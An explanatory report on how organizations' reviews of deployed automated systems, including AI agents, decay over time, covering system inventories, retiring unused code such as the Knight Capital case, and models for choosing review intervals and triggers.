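# How Review of Automated Systems Decays After Deployment, and What This Means for AI Agents

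## What post-deployment review is and how its decay is measured

In a post-deployment review, a responsible person examines whether an automated system already in use should continue, change or stop. An automated system is software that acts or decides repeatedly without a person starting each step. Organizations tend to examine such software closely before deployment, but afterwards they often review it less carefully, late, or not at all. Review decay is a decline over time in the share of systems reviewed, or in how punctual the reviews are, how thorough they are, or how often they lead to changes.

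Post-deployment review has no settled vocabulary. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) concluded that best practices, validated methods and common terms are all still at an early stage. They drew on 87 papers and three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The terms therefore need defining first, starting with the kinds of system that an organization might have to review.

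- A script is a short program that does one job, often on a schedule, such as copying the sales database to a backup disk at two every morning.
- A service account is a login that software uses instead of a person. The backup script opens the database through one, and proves its identity with a credential: a password, key or token. The account does nothing by itself, but it holds the permissions, and it can stay open long after someone deletes the script.
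- A software bot imitates a person's clicks and typing in existing applications, a technique that vendors call robotic process automation (RPA). A typical bot copies order details from emails into an old accounting screen.
- A prediction model turns data into an estimate, such as a hospital patient's risk of a dangerous infection. An alert rule is its simpler relative: a fixed condition that sets off a warning, for instance when a doctor prescribes two drugs that interact.
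- An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that chooses and carries out a series of actions using tools and accounts. One might read a customer's complaint, look up the order, settle on a refund and issue it.

Only the AI agent chooses its own next step. The other systems can still do a lot of damage, and organizations have been reviewing them for much longer.

### One invoice program over three years

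Suppose a company builds a program that reads suppliers' invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays the small ones. The head of accounts payable becomes its owner, the named person who answers for it and can change it or switch it off. In January, finance and security staff run the program on 500 old invoices and compare the results with what the clerks paid. They then sign a form allowing it to read the invoice mailbox and purchase orders and to create payments of up to $5,000. In this report, approval means a one-time decision like this one, that a system may run with stated tasks and permissions.

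From the first day, a dashboard counts invoices and rejected payments, and the owner gets an email when rejections pass 5%. This automatic collection of signals is monitoring. In August a large supplier changes its invoice layout, rejections jump, and a technician adjusts the template the same afternoon. The monitoring works, but nobody asks whether the program should keep paying invoices unattended. The company has no rule requiring the owner to re-examine the program whenever the template changes, regardless of the review schedule. With such a rule, the August repair would have been a review trigger.

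In December the security team sends the owner a list of the service account's permissions and asks whether to keep or remove each one. This is recertification, which security researchers usually call an access review. *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a periodic security audit of access privileges and a basic requirement for medium and large organizations. The owner keeps all three permissions, and can do so without looking at any payments.

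The post-deployment review comes in June of the second year. The owner and an internal auditor pull 60 payments, trace each to a delivery note, and find two invoices that the program paid twice. They also ask whether $5,000 is still a sensible limit. They keep the program running and add a check for duplicates. By June of the third year, the dashboard looks fine, but the owner has moved to another department and no one holds the review.

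Standards bodies separate monitoring from review in much the same way. *Risk Management* (2022), a Bureau of Indian Standards vocabulary identical to the international standard ISO 31073, defines monitoring as continual checking or observing to identify change from the expected level of performance, and review as an activity to determine whether something is suitable, adequate and effective for its objectives. A reviewer may therefore conclude that the expected level, which monitoring takes as given, is itself wrong. A note adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review, so both continue after approval.

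Writers on AI define monitoring more loosely. Rao and colleagues count any measurement, including evaluation, as monitoring, so a company that says it "monitors" its AI system may not mean that a person ever reconsiders it. One of their workshop participants complained that it was unclear what the plan is once someone detects an anomaly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) goes through the risk management process stage by stage for the most capable AI systems, but leaves out monitoring and review to keep the scope manageable.

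Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation, which helps explain why approval cannot replace review. Under *AS 2201*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US board that oversees auditors of listed companies, an auditor tests the two separately. To test design, the auditor checks whether the control would work if competent people ran it as prescribed. To test operation, the auditor checks whether it does run that way. Approval is mostly a design test, because there is little operation to examine yet. The distinction also applies to the review procedure, since a company can have a well-designed annual review that nobody carries out.

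### How a system departs from its approval

Drift is a growing difference between what the organization approved and what now runs. It happens when people alter the system, its surroundings change, or its permissions grow.

Parnas (1994) argues in *Software Aging* that software ages both when its owners fail to modify it as needs change and when the modifications they do make damage it. Parnas considers the objection that a program is a mathematical product, so one that is correct today will still be correct in a hundred years, and calls it true but not really relevant.

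Alteration does harm when the people making changes do not know the original design. Each fix adds an exception to the rules, and after enough fixes neither the designers nor the maintainers understand the product. Maintainers also feel too rushed to update the documentation, which grows steadily less accurate. This matters a lot for review because a reviewer who wants to know what the organization approved will consult those documents. In the invoice example, the technician who adjusted the template in August might also have tried to clear the backlog by loosening the rule for matching invoices to orders, but the approval form would still describe the old rule.

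A system can become outdated without anyone changing it. Parnas's first product, from 1960, would still do its job perfectly on the right computer, but nobody would want to use it. An unchanged program can also start producing wrong results. PCAOB allows auditors to skip the yearly retest of a fully automated control if they verify that it has not changed since the last test, and if the company's general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and still being tested. This is reasonable because fatigue and carelessness don't affect such a control. But PCAOB requires auditors to set a new baseline after a time. It gives the example of a control designed on the assumption that a file holds only positive amounts. Once credits appear in the account, the control no longer works, even though its code is the same. The invoice program would have this problem if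 a supplier began sending credit notes and the program paid them as bills.

AI systems are more exposed to changes of this kind. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) list three that tests before deployment cannot fully anticipate: the incoming data shift, users change their behaviour in response to the system's output, and people find new uses for the system. AI systems also typically give varying outputs for the same input, as Rao and colleagues point out. An auditor who confirms that nobody has altered an AI system therefore learns less about its behaviour than one who confirms the same of an interest calculation.

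Growth in permissions is a separate category because it can happen while the code and its surroundings stay the same. Suppose the company raises the invoice program's limit to $20,000 for a busy quarter-end, lets it edit suppliers' bank details, and never revokes either permission. The program behaves as before, but an error or an intruder can now cause far more harm. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, note that organizations tend to give their members too much access so that work runs smoothly. They asked ten experts, all in Germany, what share of permissions in mid-sized and large organizations is excessive, and the average estimate was 22.8%. The experts were estimating access in general, not counting permissions, and the figure for software accounts could be quite different.

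### Four measures of review

An organization can measure its reviews in four ways.

- Coverage is the share of systems that someone reviewed in the period. It depends on the list of systems being complete, since a forgotten script is missing from the top and the bottom of the fraction.
- Punctuality is the share of completed reviews that reviewers finished by the due date. Lateness can pile up: Baumer and colleagues observe that an organization might not finish one access review before the next begins.
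- Thoroughness is how much of the system the reviewer examined. It is the hardest of the four to pin down, and in practice people count something nearby, such as whether the reviewer opened the logs or tested a sample of outputs.
- Consequence is the share of completed reviews that change something: a permission removed, a setting corrected, a system switched off.

Organizations like to report coverage because it is easy to count. A hypothetical company has 100 automated systems and a rule that each must be reviewed every year.

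| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage (systems reviewed) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Punctuality (reviews finished on time) | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| Thoroughness (reviewer opened the logs) | 80% | 34% | 4% |
| Consequence (review changed something) | 18% | 6% | 0% |

In year three the company held 90 reviews, and none of them led to a change. But a board that sees only the top row will think that the review process has not changed in three years.

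Ninety reviews could all change nothing because the systems had no faults, so judging the reviewers requires an assumption about how common faults are. Suppose that one in five systems has a fault that a careful reviewer would correct, and that reviewers catch a share *d* of the faults in front of them. Each review then changes something with probability 0.2*d*, and the chance that 90 independent reviews all change nothing is (1 − 0.2*d*)^90. That chance is about two in a billion if reviewers catch every fault, and about 16% if they catch one in ten. It drops below 5% once *d* reaches about one in six, so reviewers who catch a larger share than that would be unlikely to complete 90 reviews without changing anything.

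The conclusion depends on the assumed fault rate. A low consequence figure would be good news if earlier reviews had removed most of the faults, so an organization needs some independent estimate of how many remain before it can tell whether the figure reflects fewer faults or weaker review. In the table, the sharp drop in thoroughness makes fewer faults an unlikely explanation.

Baumer and colleagues cite a real-world case study that shows a similar pattern. Reviewers revoked 1.2% of the permissions they looked at, while experts estimated that nearly 23% of permissions are excessive. Taken at face value, these figures mean the reviewers caught about one excessive permission in nineteen. That ratio is rough because the first figure comes from one organization's records and the second from ten experts' general impressions, but only a very large error in the experts' estimate would explain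 the gap. The permissions belonged to people, so the case study doesn't show whether reviewers do better or worse with software accounts.

A higher consequence figure is not always better either. A reviewer who removes permissions at random will score well and interrupt everyone's work.

### Ranking the evidence

Some evidence that an organization reviews its systems is much stronger than other evidence. The PCAOB ranks an auditor's tests of a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: asking people, watching them, inspecting documents, and performing the control again. Asking alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. The PCAOB wrote this guidance for financial reporting, but it applies to reviews of automated systems with little adjustment.

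A written policy is the weakest evidence, because it shows only what an organization intends and supports no figure for any of the four measures. Survey answers are slightly stronger, but they are still inquiry, done on a large scale. Surveying hospitals about whether they evaluate their prediction models, for example, collects what respondents believe and are willing to report. Such answers can give a rough idea of coverage, but they are poor evidence of thoroughness because few people describe their own reviews as careless.

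Audited records are much stronger evidence. An auditor who asks for the dated file of each review, as in the US federal audit of software bots, can work out coverage, punctuality and often consequence. But the reliability of internal documents depends on the controls over producing them, as the PCAOB acknowledges in its standard on audit evidence. If a workflow tool marks each review complete when its deadline passes, the file will show every review as done on time, even if nobody did it.

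The strongest evidence comes from measuring the systems themselves, by comparing an account's current permissions with the approved ones, rerunning a prediction model on recent cases, or repeating a sample of reviews and counting what the original reviewers missed. Of the four kinds of evidence, only this one measures thoroughness directly. It is rare because it is expensive.

According to PCAOB, it generally takes less evidence to conclude that a control is failing than to conclude that it works. For example, one account that kept its payment rights for two years after its program was retired is enough to refute a company's claim that it reviews every account. PCAOB also says that an auditor cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors elsewhere, so a company cannot cite a lack of bot incidents as proof that its bot reviews work.

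### Low review and decaying review

Most studies of how organizations review automated systems measure review at only one point in time. Suppose an auditor finds that 40% of systems had a review in the past year. That rate is low, but it could have fallen from 80%, stayed the same, or risen from 20%. Comparing old systems with new ones at a single date doesn't solve the problem, because the older systems may have entered service under weaker rules, and the worst of them may already have been retired. To show decay, researchers have to follow the same systems over time.

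The clearest model for such a study is *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012), which used repeated US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of pharmaceutical plants around the world to track how well the plants kept to their quality routines. The tendency for adherence to decay was widespread, though its strength varied considerably between plants. Inspections halted the decay. Mergers appeared to cause it, while being acquired seemed to have the opposite effect. The study could measure decay because its model included the time since the last inspection. A later *Erratum* made one correction, changing an estimate involving that variable from −0.037 to 0.037.

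This decline is surprising because people usually get better at what they do every day. In the University of Illinois' *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand explains that people inevitably become complacent about following steps. Mergers add distraction, as staff worry about their jobs and argue over whose methods will prevail. Anand did not think the FDA needed to visit every month, and suggested that companies could do more of their own inspections.

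Reviews of software probably decay too, since a yearly review of a bot is also a routine that people perform, with a dull checklist and usually no visible reward. But the study measured adherence at drug plants, not the rate at which software reviews might decay. Any study of reviews will also share one of its difficulties. Researchers saw the plants' adherence only when an inspector came, and the inspector's visit changed it.

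A comparable study of automated systems would start with every system an organization approved in one quarter and record all four measures for each one every year, using the same standard of thoroughness. It would keep data on retired systems up to the date they stopped, so that dropping them could not make the average look better. The study would not need sophisticated statistics, but it would need a complete list of the systems running at the start.

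## Listing what runs, naming an owner and switching off the rest

When Microsoft was preparing to move its computing to the cloud in the mid-2010s, it had no good inventory of its servers and did not always know who owned them, according to its *Moving from a ‘Scream Test’ to holistic lifecycle management*. Its engineers expected to retire a small number of machines but found that about 15% were unused. Scripts are harder to count than servers, which have to be bought and therefore appear in the accounts.

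### Why nobody reviews scripts

An analyst who writes twenty lines of code to email a sales report every Monday doesn't have to buy anything and usually doesn't need approval, so the script skips the steps that would put a larger system on somebody's list. Spreadsheet macros, which are small programs stored inside a workbook, are even easier to miss because people copy them along with the file.

Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan (2020) report in *Introducing Piranha* that even when they could identify who had written a piece of code at the ride-hailing company Uber, that person might have changed teams or left. Uber's developers also had little incentive to clean up, according to InfoQ (2020).

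People notice a script when it fails, but one that runs without errors can do useless work for years. ENERGY STAR's *Identify and remove unused servers*, guidance from the US energy-efficiency programme, describes the same problem with hardware, where monitoring tools usually track whether a machine is available and fast, so they can overlook one that nobody uses. It adds that busy staff don't treat unused servers as urgent and may be afraid to turn anything off.

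### Building the inventory

Searching the places where software runs or leaves traces is a better way to start than asking staff what they have automated, because staff won't mention the items they have forgotten, which are the ones that matter most.

1. Export every entry from the schedulers, the programs that start jobs at set times. Operating systems, databases and cloud services each have their own.
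2. Search the code repositories, where developers store their programs, and search the shared drives for workbooks that contain macros.
3. Go through a year of login records for service accounts. A login that matches nothing on the list points to a program that the search missed, perhaps a script on someone's laptop or an AI agent that nobody registered.
4. Name an owner for each item. Try whoever last changed it, then whoever receives its error messages, then whoever uses its output. If they have all gone, the head of the department that benefits should own it until someone else accepts.
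5. Keep the item, reassign it or switch it off, and record the reason and the date.

A few rows of a hypothetical company's list might look like this.

| Item | Found in | Last ran | Owner | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup of the sales database | Scheduler | Last night | Database manager | Keep |
| Macro that formats the quarterly board report | Shared drive | Seven weeks ago | Left in March | Reassign to finance |
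| Script that sends orders to a former warehouse | Login records | Last night | Unknown | Switch off |
| Old discount rule | Code repository | Two years ago | Moved to another team | Switch off |

Run records are good evidence of whether a program is still in use if a person has to start it. Google engineer Norman (2023) explains that the company's internal programs log each run, and an automated system proposes deleting those that nobody has run for a long time. But Google has to ignore runs by its automatic tests, which would otherwise make dead code look active forever. Scheduled jobs have the same problem, because the scheduler starts them whether or not anyone wants the result. The warehouse script, for example, ran last night even though it is useless. For these jobs, the person compiling the list has to find out who uses the output.

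An owner's claim to need a server is also not enough reason to keep it running. Microsoft's *Managing resource efficiency in Azure and on-premises datacenters* (2015) reports that server owners typically say they need the server, and attributes some of this to hoarding. It is more useful to ask what would stop working if the server were switched off, and who would notice first.

### How long old code stays in place

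The best measurements concern feature flags, which are switches that turn code on or off without a new release. Developers usually mean them to be temporary, and version control records the date when someone adds or removes one. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) takes these dates from the histories of two large open-source projects: eight and a half years of Kubernetes, which manages software across many servers, and five years of GitLab, a software development platform. Kubernetes developers added 603 flags and removed 448, while GitLab developers added 3,442 and removed 3,038. Kubernetes developers reformatted or re-sorted their list of flags three times, which shows up as large batches of additions and removals, so the difference between the two Kubernetes totals is more reliable than either total.

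Tërnava used a survival estimate, which treats a flag still in the code as having lasted at least until the end of the study. Averaging only the removed flags would understate how long flags last, because many of the oldest are still there. By this estimate, half of Kubernetes' flags stayed for at least 734 days and half of GitLab's for at least 185. Eight flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab, 5% to 6% of those still in place, were older than any flag developers had removed from the same project. The study measured age and not use, so some of these flags may still have a purpose.

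Companies that clean up feature flags need to define neglect. The delivery company DoorDash considers a flag stale if the code still refers to it, nobody has modified it for 90 days, and nobody has retired or exempted it. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) reports that 1,659 of DoorDash's more than 56,000 flags were stale in May 2026. That is only about 3%, but developers create about 2,300 new flags a month, and the backlog was growing faster than teams could clear it.

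Uber's rule is similar, and each team sets its own period, for example eight weeks. Every week its tool, Piranha, drafts code changes to delete stale flags and sends each one to the flag's author. By March 2020 Uber had used Piranha to remove around 2,000 flags from its Android and iPhone apps. Barik and colleagues concede that age is a rough guide, because developers keep some flags as emergency off-switches. The figures from Uber and DoorDash are also operational counts. They show that stale flags pile up, but not how long each one had been useless.

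Build workflows, the scripts that test and publish software when developers change it, get more attention. *An Empirical Study of the Evolution of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Rostami Mazrae, Decan and colleagues, 2026) followed 236,775 workflow files in 47,488 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub from 2019 to 2025. Developers changed a file every 159 days on average, with a median of 82 days. This is evidence that not everyone forgets scripts once they work. But the sample consists of popular and active projects, where neglect is least likely, and someone who edits a line has not necessarily asked whether the workflow should exist. Nearly 30,000 of the files went through bursts of at least three edits, each within an hour of the one before, which the researchers interpret as likely attempts to repair a failing workflow.

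*Beyond the YAML File* (2026) describes a neglected repository that had 13 workflows set up but run records for only two. Scheduled scripts and macros inside companies rarely leave a public history, so comparable figures for them are much harder to get.

### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460 million in one morning because of code it had stopped using nine years earlier. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described the events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied most of the findings.

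The old code, Power Peg, belonged to a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped the process once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders without limit if anything activated it.

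In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check, and nobody noticed the mistake. The same flag therefore started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

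Starting at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders and kept sending them. Within about 45 minutes, Knight's servers had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, so Power Peg responded to the flag on those as well.

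Knight periodically reviewed its trading controls, but according to the SEC, the reviewers never considered whether the firm needed controls on unused code left on its servers. Before they could evaluate anything, they had to spend considerable time correcting an incomplete description of the firm's systems. One trading desk, which had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011 by trading on leftover test data, did not appear in that description until July 2012.

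The unused code was one of several causes. The SEC says that a simple double-check of the installation or proper attention to the emails could have prevented the disaster. But if Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the missed server could not have run it.

### Switching off safely

Disabling a script before deleting it is safer, because staff can restore a disabled script in minutes. Meta's *Automating data removal* (2023) describes this approach for stored data that appears unused. An automated system checks whether any code refers to the data and whether any live service reads it. If it finds neither, it notifies the responsible team, waits, and then blocks all access. Anything that still depends on the data then produces an error while the data still exists. The system deletes the data after a further wait, and many of Meta's systems keep backups even then.

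Microsoft used a cruder version, called a scream test, on its servers. In the first week, anyone logging in saw a message asking them to contact the IT department. In the second week the server restarted every four hours, and in the third it became unusable. In the fourth, the team asked for permission to retire it. Microsoft put 15,000 servers through this process in seven months, and 98% drew a response within 30 days.

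Four weeks is too short for a job that runs rarely. A four-week test started at a random time has roughly a one in three chance of overlapping with a quarterly job and a one in thirteen chance with an annual one. Microsoft warns that some machines are needed only at busy times of the year. A script connected to year-end accounts should therefore stay disabled, with a copy saved, until a year-end has passed without anyone complaining. For features used once every few years, Meta's *Automating product deprecation* (2023) argues that keeping the code is usually worse than building something new for the next occasion. This is sensible for a feature tied to a big event, but less so for a script containing tax rules that someone would have to work out again.

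Companies also differ on what to do when nobody answers. Uber waits for the author to approve a deletion, and had to add a program that sends reminders. Meta goes ahead without a reply. Meta's default suits forgotten systems better, since many have nobody left to reply, but it depends on good usage data and a period in which staff can reverse the decision. An organization with patchy logs could disable a system when nobody replies and still require a named person to approve its deletion.

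Staff should remove a script before deleting the data table it writes to, because the script may otherwise fill the table again. They should also close the script's service account.

Setting an expiry date at creation avoids much of this investigation. Kubernetes developers write the planned removal into a flag's definition. For example, a feature that is stable in release 1.33 should lose its flag in 1.36. But the countdown begins only when the feature becomes stable, and one flag from 2019 guarded a feature that was still experimental more than six years later. A calendar date is harder to put off, especially if the script stops on that date unless its owner renews it.

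Developers can also prepare the deletion on the day they create the flag, while they remember every piece of code it touches. *Software Development with Feature Toggles* (2019) lists this among practitioners' methods, but its only evidence is one practitioner's report that the method worked well for their team. It gives no examples from companies' own materials.

### Whether it is cheaper to leave a script alone

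A manager might reasonably object that leaving an old script alone takes no effort, whereas investigating it takes time and switching it off could break something. The best support for this comes from *How Much Does Unused Code Matter for Maintenance?*, in which Eder, Junker and colleagues recorded which parts of a business system at the reinsurer Munich Re ran between late 2008 and early 2011. A quarter of the system's 25,390 methods, the small units that make up a program, never ran in that time, but they accounted for only 7.6% of developers' changes. In a sample of 27 cases where developers had changed unused code, 13 involved code that was unnecessary or no longer in its original place, which suggests that about 3.6% of all maintenance was wasted. The researchers concluded that unused code was not a severe problem for maintaining this system.

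That result has limits. Most of the developers had worked on the system from the start, and the researchers expected more waste where staff change often. The study also counted maintenance work, not accidents or intrusions. Asking why code never ran was useful in itself, because some of it should have been running. In one case, the system was skipping a check on incoming data, so users could enter inconsistent records.

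At Google, by contrast, Norman reports that automatic deletion has removed nearly 5% of the company's C++ code and has paid for itself tens of times over in saved maintenance. But Google can spread the cost of building such a tool over billions of lines of code, and Norman accepts that the investment won't make sense everywhere.

Whether removing a single item is worthwhile depends on the cost of removal, the possible loss and its probability. DoorDash estimates that removing a flag by hand takes one to two hours, or about $150 if an engineer's hour costs $100. If the worst plausible accident would cost $10,000, removal pays for itself only if the chance of that accident is above 1.5%. For many old scripts, the chance would be lower.

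AI has made removal much cheaper. Chandratre and Datar examined 50 removals by DoorDash's AI agents. An engineer first confirmed which setting the code should keep. Engineers accepted 45 of the removals, some after small revisions, at an average cost of $4.79 and 13.8 minutes each. The other five were incomplete deletions, and the researchers observed no new bugs in any of the 50. If an engineer's checking adds $25, the break-even chance in the example falls to about 0.3%. Disabling a scheduled script often takes even less work, because it can require changing only one setting.

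The objection also assumes that someone knows the script is harmless. Power Peg may have looked harmless in 2003. It became dangerous when Knight moved the counter in 2005, and again when developers reused its flag in 2012. A script that only reads public data and writes to a folder can probably stay if it is on the list with an owner and a review date. A script that can make payments, change records or log in to other systems is worth disabling as soon as nobody can say what it is for.

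## Deciding how often to review and what should trigger a review

After deciding which systems to keep, an organization has to choose when to review each one. Yearly review, the obvious default, can be far too infrequent for some systems and wastefully frequent for others. Maintenance engineers face the same choice with equipment whose failures stay hidden until someone checks, such as a standby generator, and their simplest model also works for software.

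### The simplest inspection model

The model compares the cost of reviews with the cost of undetected faults. Suppose the organization reviews the system every *T* years, and each review costs *c* dollars and finds every fault. Faults arise at an average rate of *r* a year, and each costs *h* dollars a year until someone fixes it at the next review.

It then holds 1/*T* reviews a year, which cost *c*/*T*. A fault is equally likely to arise at any point between two reviews, so on average it lasts for half the interval, *T*/2. The textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* reaches the same average by approximating the failure distribution with straight lines. Each fault therefore costs *hT*/2, and the total is:

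yearly cost = *c*/*T* + *rhT*/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative, −*c*/*T*² + *rh*/2, equals zero, which gives:

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rh*))

If a review costs $2,000, a fault arises every two years on average (*r* = 0.5), and an undetected fault costs $20,000 a year, the best interval between reviews is √0.4 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

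| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews | Yearly cost of undetected faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $8,000 | $1,250 | $9,250 |
| 7.6 months | $3,160 | $3,160 | $6,320 |
| 1 year | $2,000 | $5,000 | $7,000 |
| 3 years | $670 | $15,000 | $15,670 |

The total cost changes little near the best interval. An annual review costs only 11% more than the optimum, and an interval twice as long as the best one costs 25% more. This helps because few organizations know their fault rates. Finding the exact optimum requires knowing the failure distribution, so *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* offers a simple approximation instead. But a large error is expensive, and reviewing every three years costs about two and a half times as much as the best schedule.

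Because of the square root, the best interval changes proportionally less than its inputs. It halves to 3.8 months if faults arise four times as often (*r* = 2), if each fault does four times the harm, or if reviews cost a quarter as much, for instance because AI does most of the reviewing.

### Where the assumptions fail

The fault rate is unlikely to stay constant. Machines wear out, and *Maintenance Theory of Reliability* shows that the best inspection intervals get shorter over time if the failure distribution meets a condition that rules out a falling failure rate. *An inspection maintenance strategy using the inspection factor* (2008) recommends that inspection frequency closely follow the equipment's hazard rate, its chance of failing at each age. Software doesn't wear out from running. Its fault rate is more likely to jump when someone changes the code, data or permissions, then fall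 as people find the resulting problems. A schedule that followed this rate would concentrate reviews after launch and after each large change.

Reviewers also miss faults. If they catch each fault with probability *d* at every review, a fault lasts for *T*(1/*d* − 1/2) on average instead of *T*/2. If they catch half the faults, the best interval in the example falls from 7.6 to 4.4 months, and the lowest possible cost rises from $6,300 to about $11,000 a year. It would be worth paying up to an extra $4,600 a year for reviewers who catch everything. This assumes that each review is an independent chance to catch the fault. A reviewer who always follows the same checklist will probably keep missing the same fault, and more frequent reviews won't help. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for tests that can miss faults and take time to carry out.

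Some accidents don't fit the model's assumption of steady yearly harm. At Knight Capital, no review schedule could have caught the problem after trading began, but even infrequent reviews in the years before would have given staff several chances to find the unused code. In cases like this, the review interval should depend on how long a dangerous condition usually exists before it causes damage. *What's the right Inspection Frequency for Equipment?*, an article in the maintenance trade magazine Maintworld, similarly argues that how fast a fault develops should set the inspection interval for machinery, and that the equipment's importance should only adjust it.

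### Why reviewers relax after clean results

Most reviews find nothing, even on the right schedule. In the example, the chance that no fault arises in 7.6 months is about 73%, and the chance of four clean reviews in a row is about 28%. After four clean reviews, a reviewer may reasonably wonder whether a fifth is worth doing.

Probability theory partly supports this reaction. Suppose that every review has the same unknown chance *p* of finding a fault. The reviewer starts with a uniform prior, which means treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* clean reviews in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the reviewer weights each value of *p* by that amount and takes the average:

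∫*p*(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = 1/((*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)) ÷ 1/(*n* + 1) = 1/(*n* + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The estimated probability that the next review finds a fault is 1/2 before any review, 1/3 after one clean review and 1/10 after eight. If finding a fault prevents a year of harm, worth $20,000, the ninth review has an expected benefit of $2,000, which equals its cost. If the ninth is also clean, the expected benefit of the tenth falls to about $1,800, so it no longer seems worth the money.

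This is reasonable as long as the system and its surroundings stay the same. But suppose a supplier replaces the AI model behind an agent after the eighth clean review. If the old results are no guide to the new version, the estimate should return to 1/2, five times the reviewer's current estimate of 1/10. If there is only a one in four chance that the old results no longer apply, the estimate should be 0.25 × 1/2 + 0.75 × 1/10 = 1/5, double the current one. A reviewer who never hears about the replacement will keep using 1/10 and will probably relax further.

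The formula also estimates the chance of *finding* a fault, so the estimate falls when reviews are careless as well as when the system is sound. An organization should therefore lengthen the interval after reviews that find no faults only if it has evidence that the reviews were thorough and that the system has not changed since.

### Who pays for a review and who benefits

A team that has all the numbers it needs to decide how often to review may still review too rarely, because its interests differ from those of the organization as a whole and its effort is hard to observe. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal (the organization) relies on the agent (the reviewing team). "Agent" in this sense means a person, team or firm, not an AI agent.

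Reviews use the team's own budget and time, while most of the harm from a missed fault falls on customers and other departments, so even a diligent, honest team can end up reviewing too rarely. If the team bears 4% of that harm, it minimizes its own costs by reviewing about every 38 months, an interval five times as long as the best one for the organization. Switching to that schedule saves the team about $2,000 a year but raises the organization's total cost by about $10,000.

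A manager can also see the hours a team spent on reviews, but not the failures those reviews prevented, such as double payments. Because no fault arises in 73% of the intervals in the example, a team that skips a review will usually look more efficient than one that does it.

Owners of automated systems may benefit from making them harder to review. *Contract Design With Safety Inspections* (2023) models a principal who decides how often to inspect several agents, and finds that when some cost more to inspect than others, the best plan may leave some uninspected. Agents who raise the cost of inspecting them might therefore escape inspection and earn more. A department whose bot keeps no logs could get the same advantage without intending to. Charging each department for reviews of its own systems would give it a reason to keep good logs, provided someone else sets the review schedule.

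These results are theoretical and don't show how strongly real teams respond to such incentives. But they suggest that reminding people to be diligent won't be enough if skipping a review always benefits the person who skips it.

### Fixed dates, review triggers and risk tiers

Reviews on fixed dates are easy to plan, and anyone can see when one is late, but people can prepare for them. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) describes the risk of "window dressing", where a firm works hard just before an inspection and slackens afterwards. In the paper's model, a regulator pays to inspect a firm whose quality changes over time. Fixed dates work best there when the regulator mainly wants information, and random inspections work best when it mainly needs to keep the firm working hard.

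If both matter, the best policy is a mixture. After an inspection, each firm gets a fixed "holiday" with no inspections. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest into a pool, where they could be inspected at any time. With an old script, there is nobody to motivate, so little is lost by reviewing it on fixed dates. Surprise reviews make more sense for work that people have to keep up, such as an owner's weekly check of an agent's logs.

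A fixed review interval can be based on usage instead of calendar time. Varas and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration requires one type of aircraft check every 400 to 600 flight hours. An organization could similarly review an AI agent after every 10,000 actions, so the next review would come sooner if people used the agent more.

With any fixed interval, a fault introduced the day after a review can last until the next one. Triggers avoid this by prompting a review when something changes. Suppose a supplier updates an agent's model six times a year, and each update has a 25% chance of introducing a fault. Other faults still arise once every two years, so *r* is 2. Scheduled reviews alone would cost at least $12,600 a year, approximately. If staff also run a $500 check after each update, which catches any fault the update introduced, and keep the full review every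 7.6 months for everything else, the total falls to about $9,300 a year.

If every update triggered a full $2,000 review, the total would be about $12,800, slightly more than with calendar reviews alone. A trigger should therefore usually start a review of only what changed, with full reviews reserved for large changes.

Triggers only work if someone notices the event. A supplier might update a model without telling its customers, and slow changes, such as a shift in the kinds of request an agent receives, may never produce a qualifying event. US bank guidance no longer calls for annual reviews of models, but an organization that drops fixed dates depends entirely on noticing changes. It is safer to keep a long fixed interval between reviews as a backstop.

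An owner's own report can also trigger a review. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models an inspected party that can disclose its own failures to comply. In the model, the principal does best by inspecting periodically and suspending the inspections while the party reports that it is not complying. An inspector learns little by checking for a problem that the owner has already admitted. An organization could let an owner who reports a fault postpone the routine review until the repair is finished, and then examine the repair. Owners would then have less reason to keep quiet about faults.

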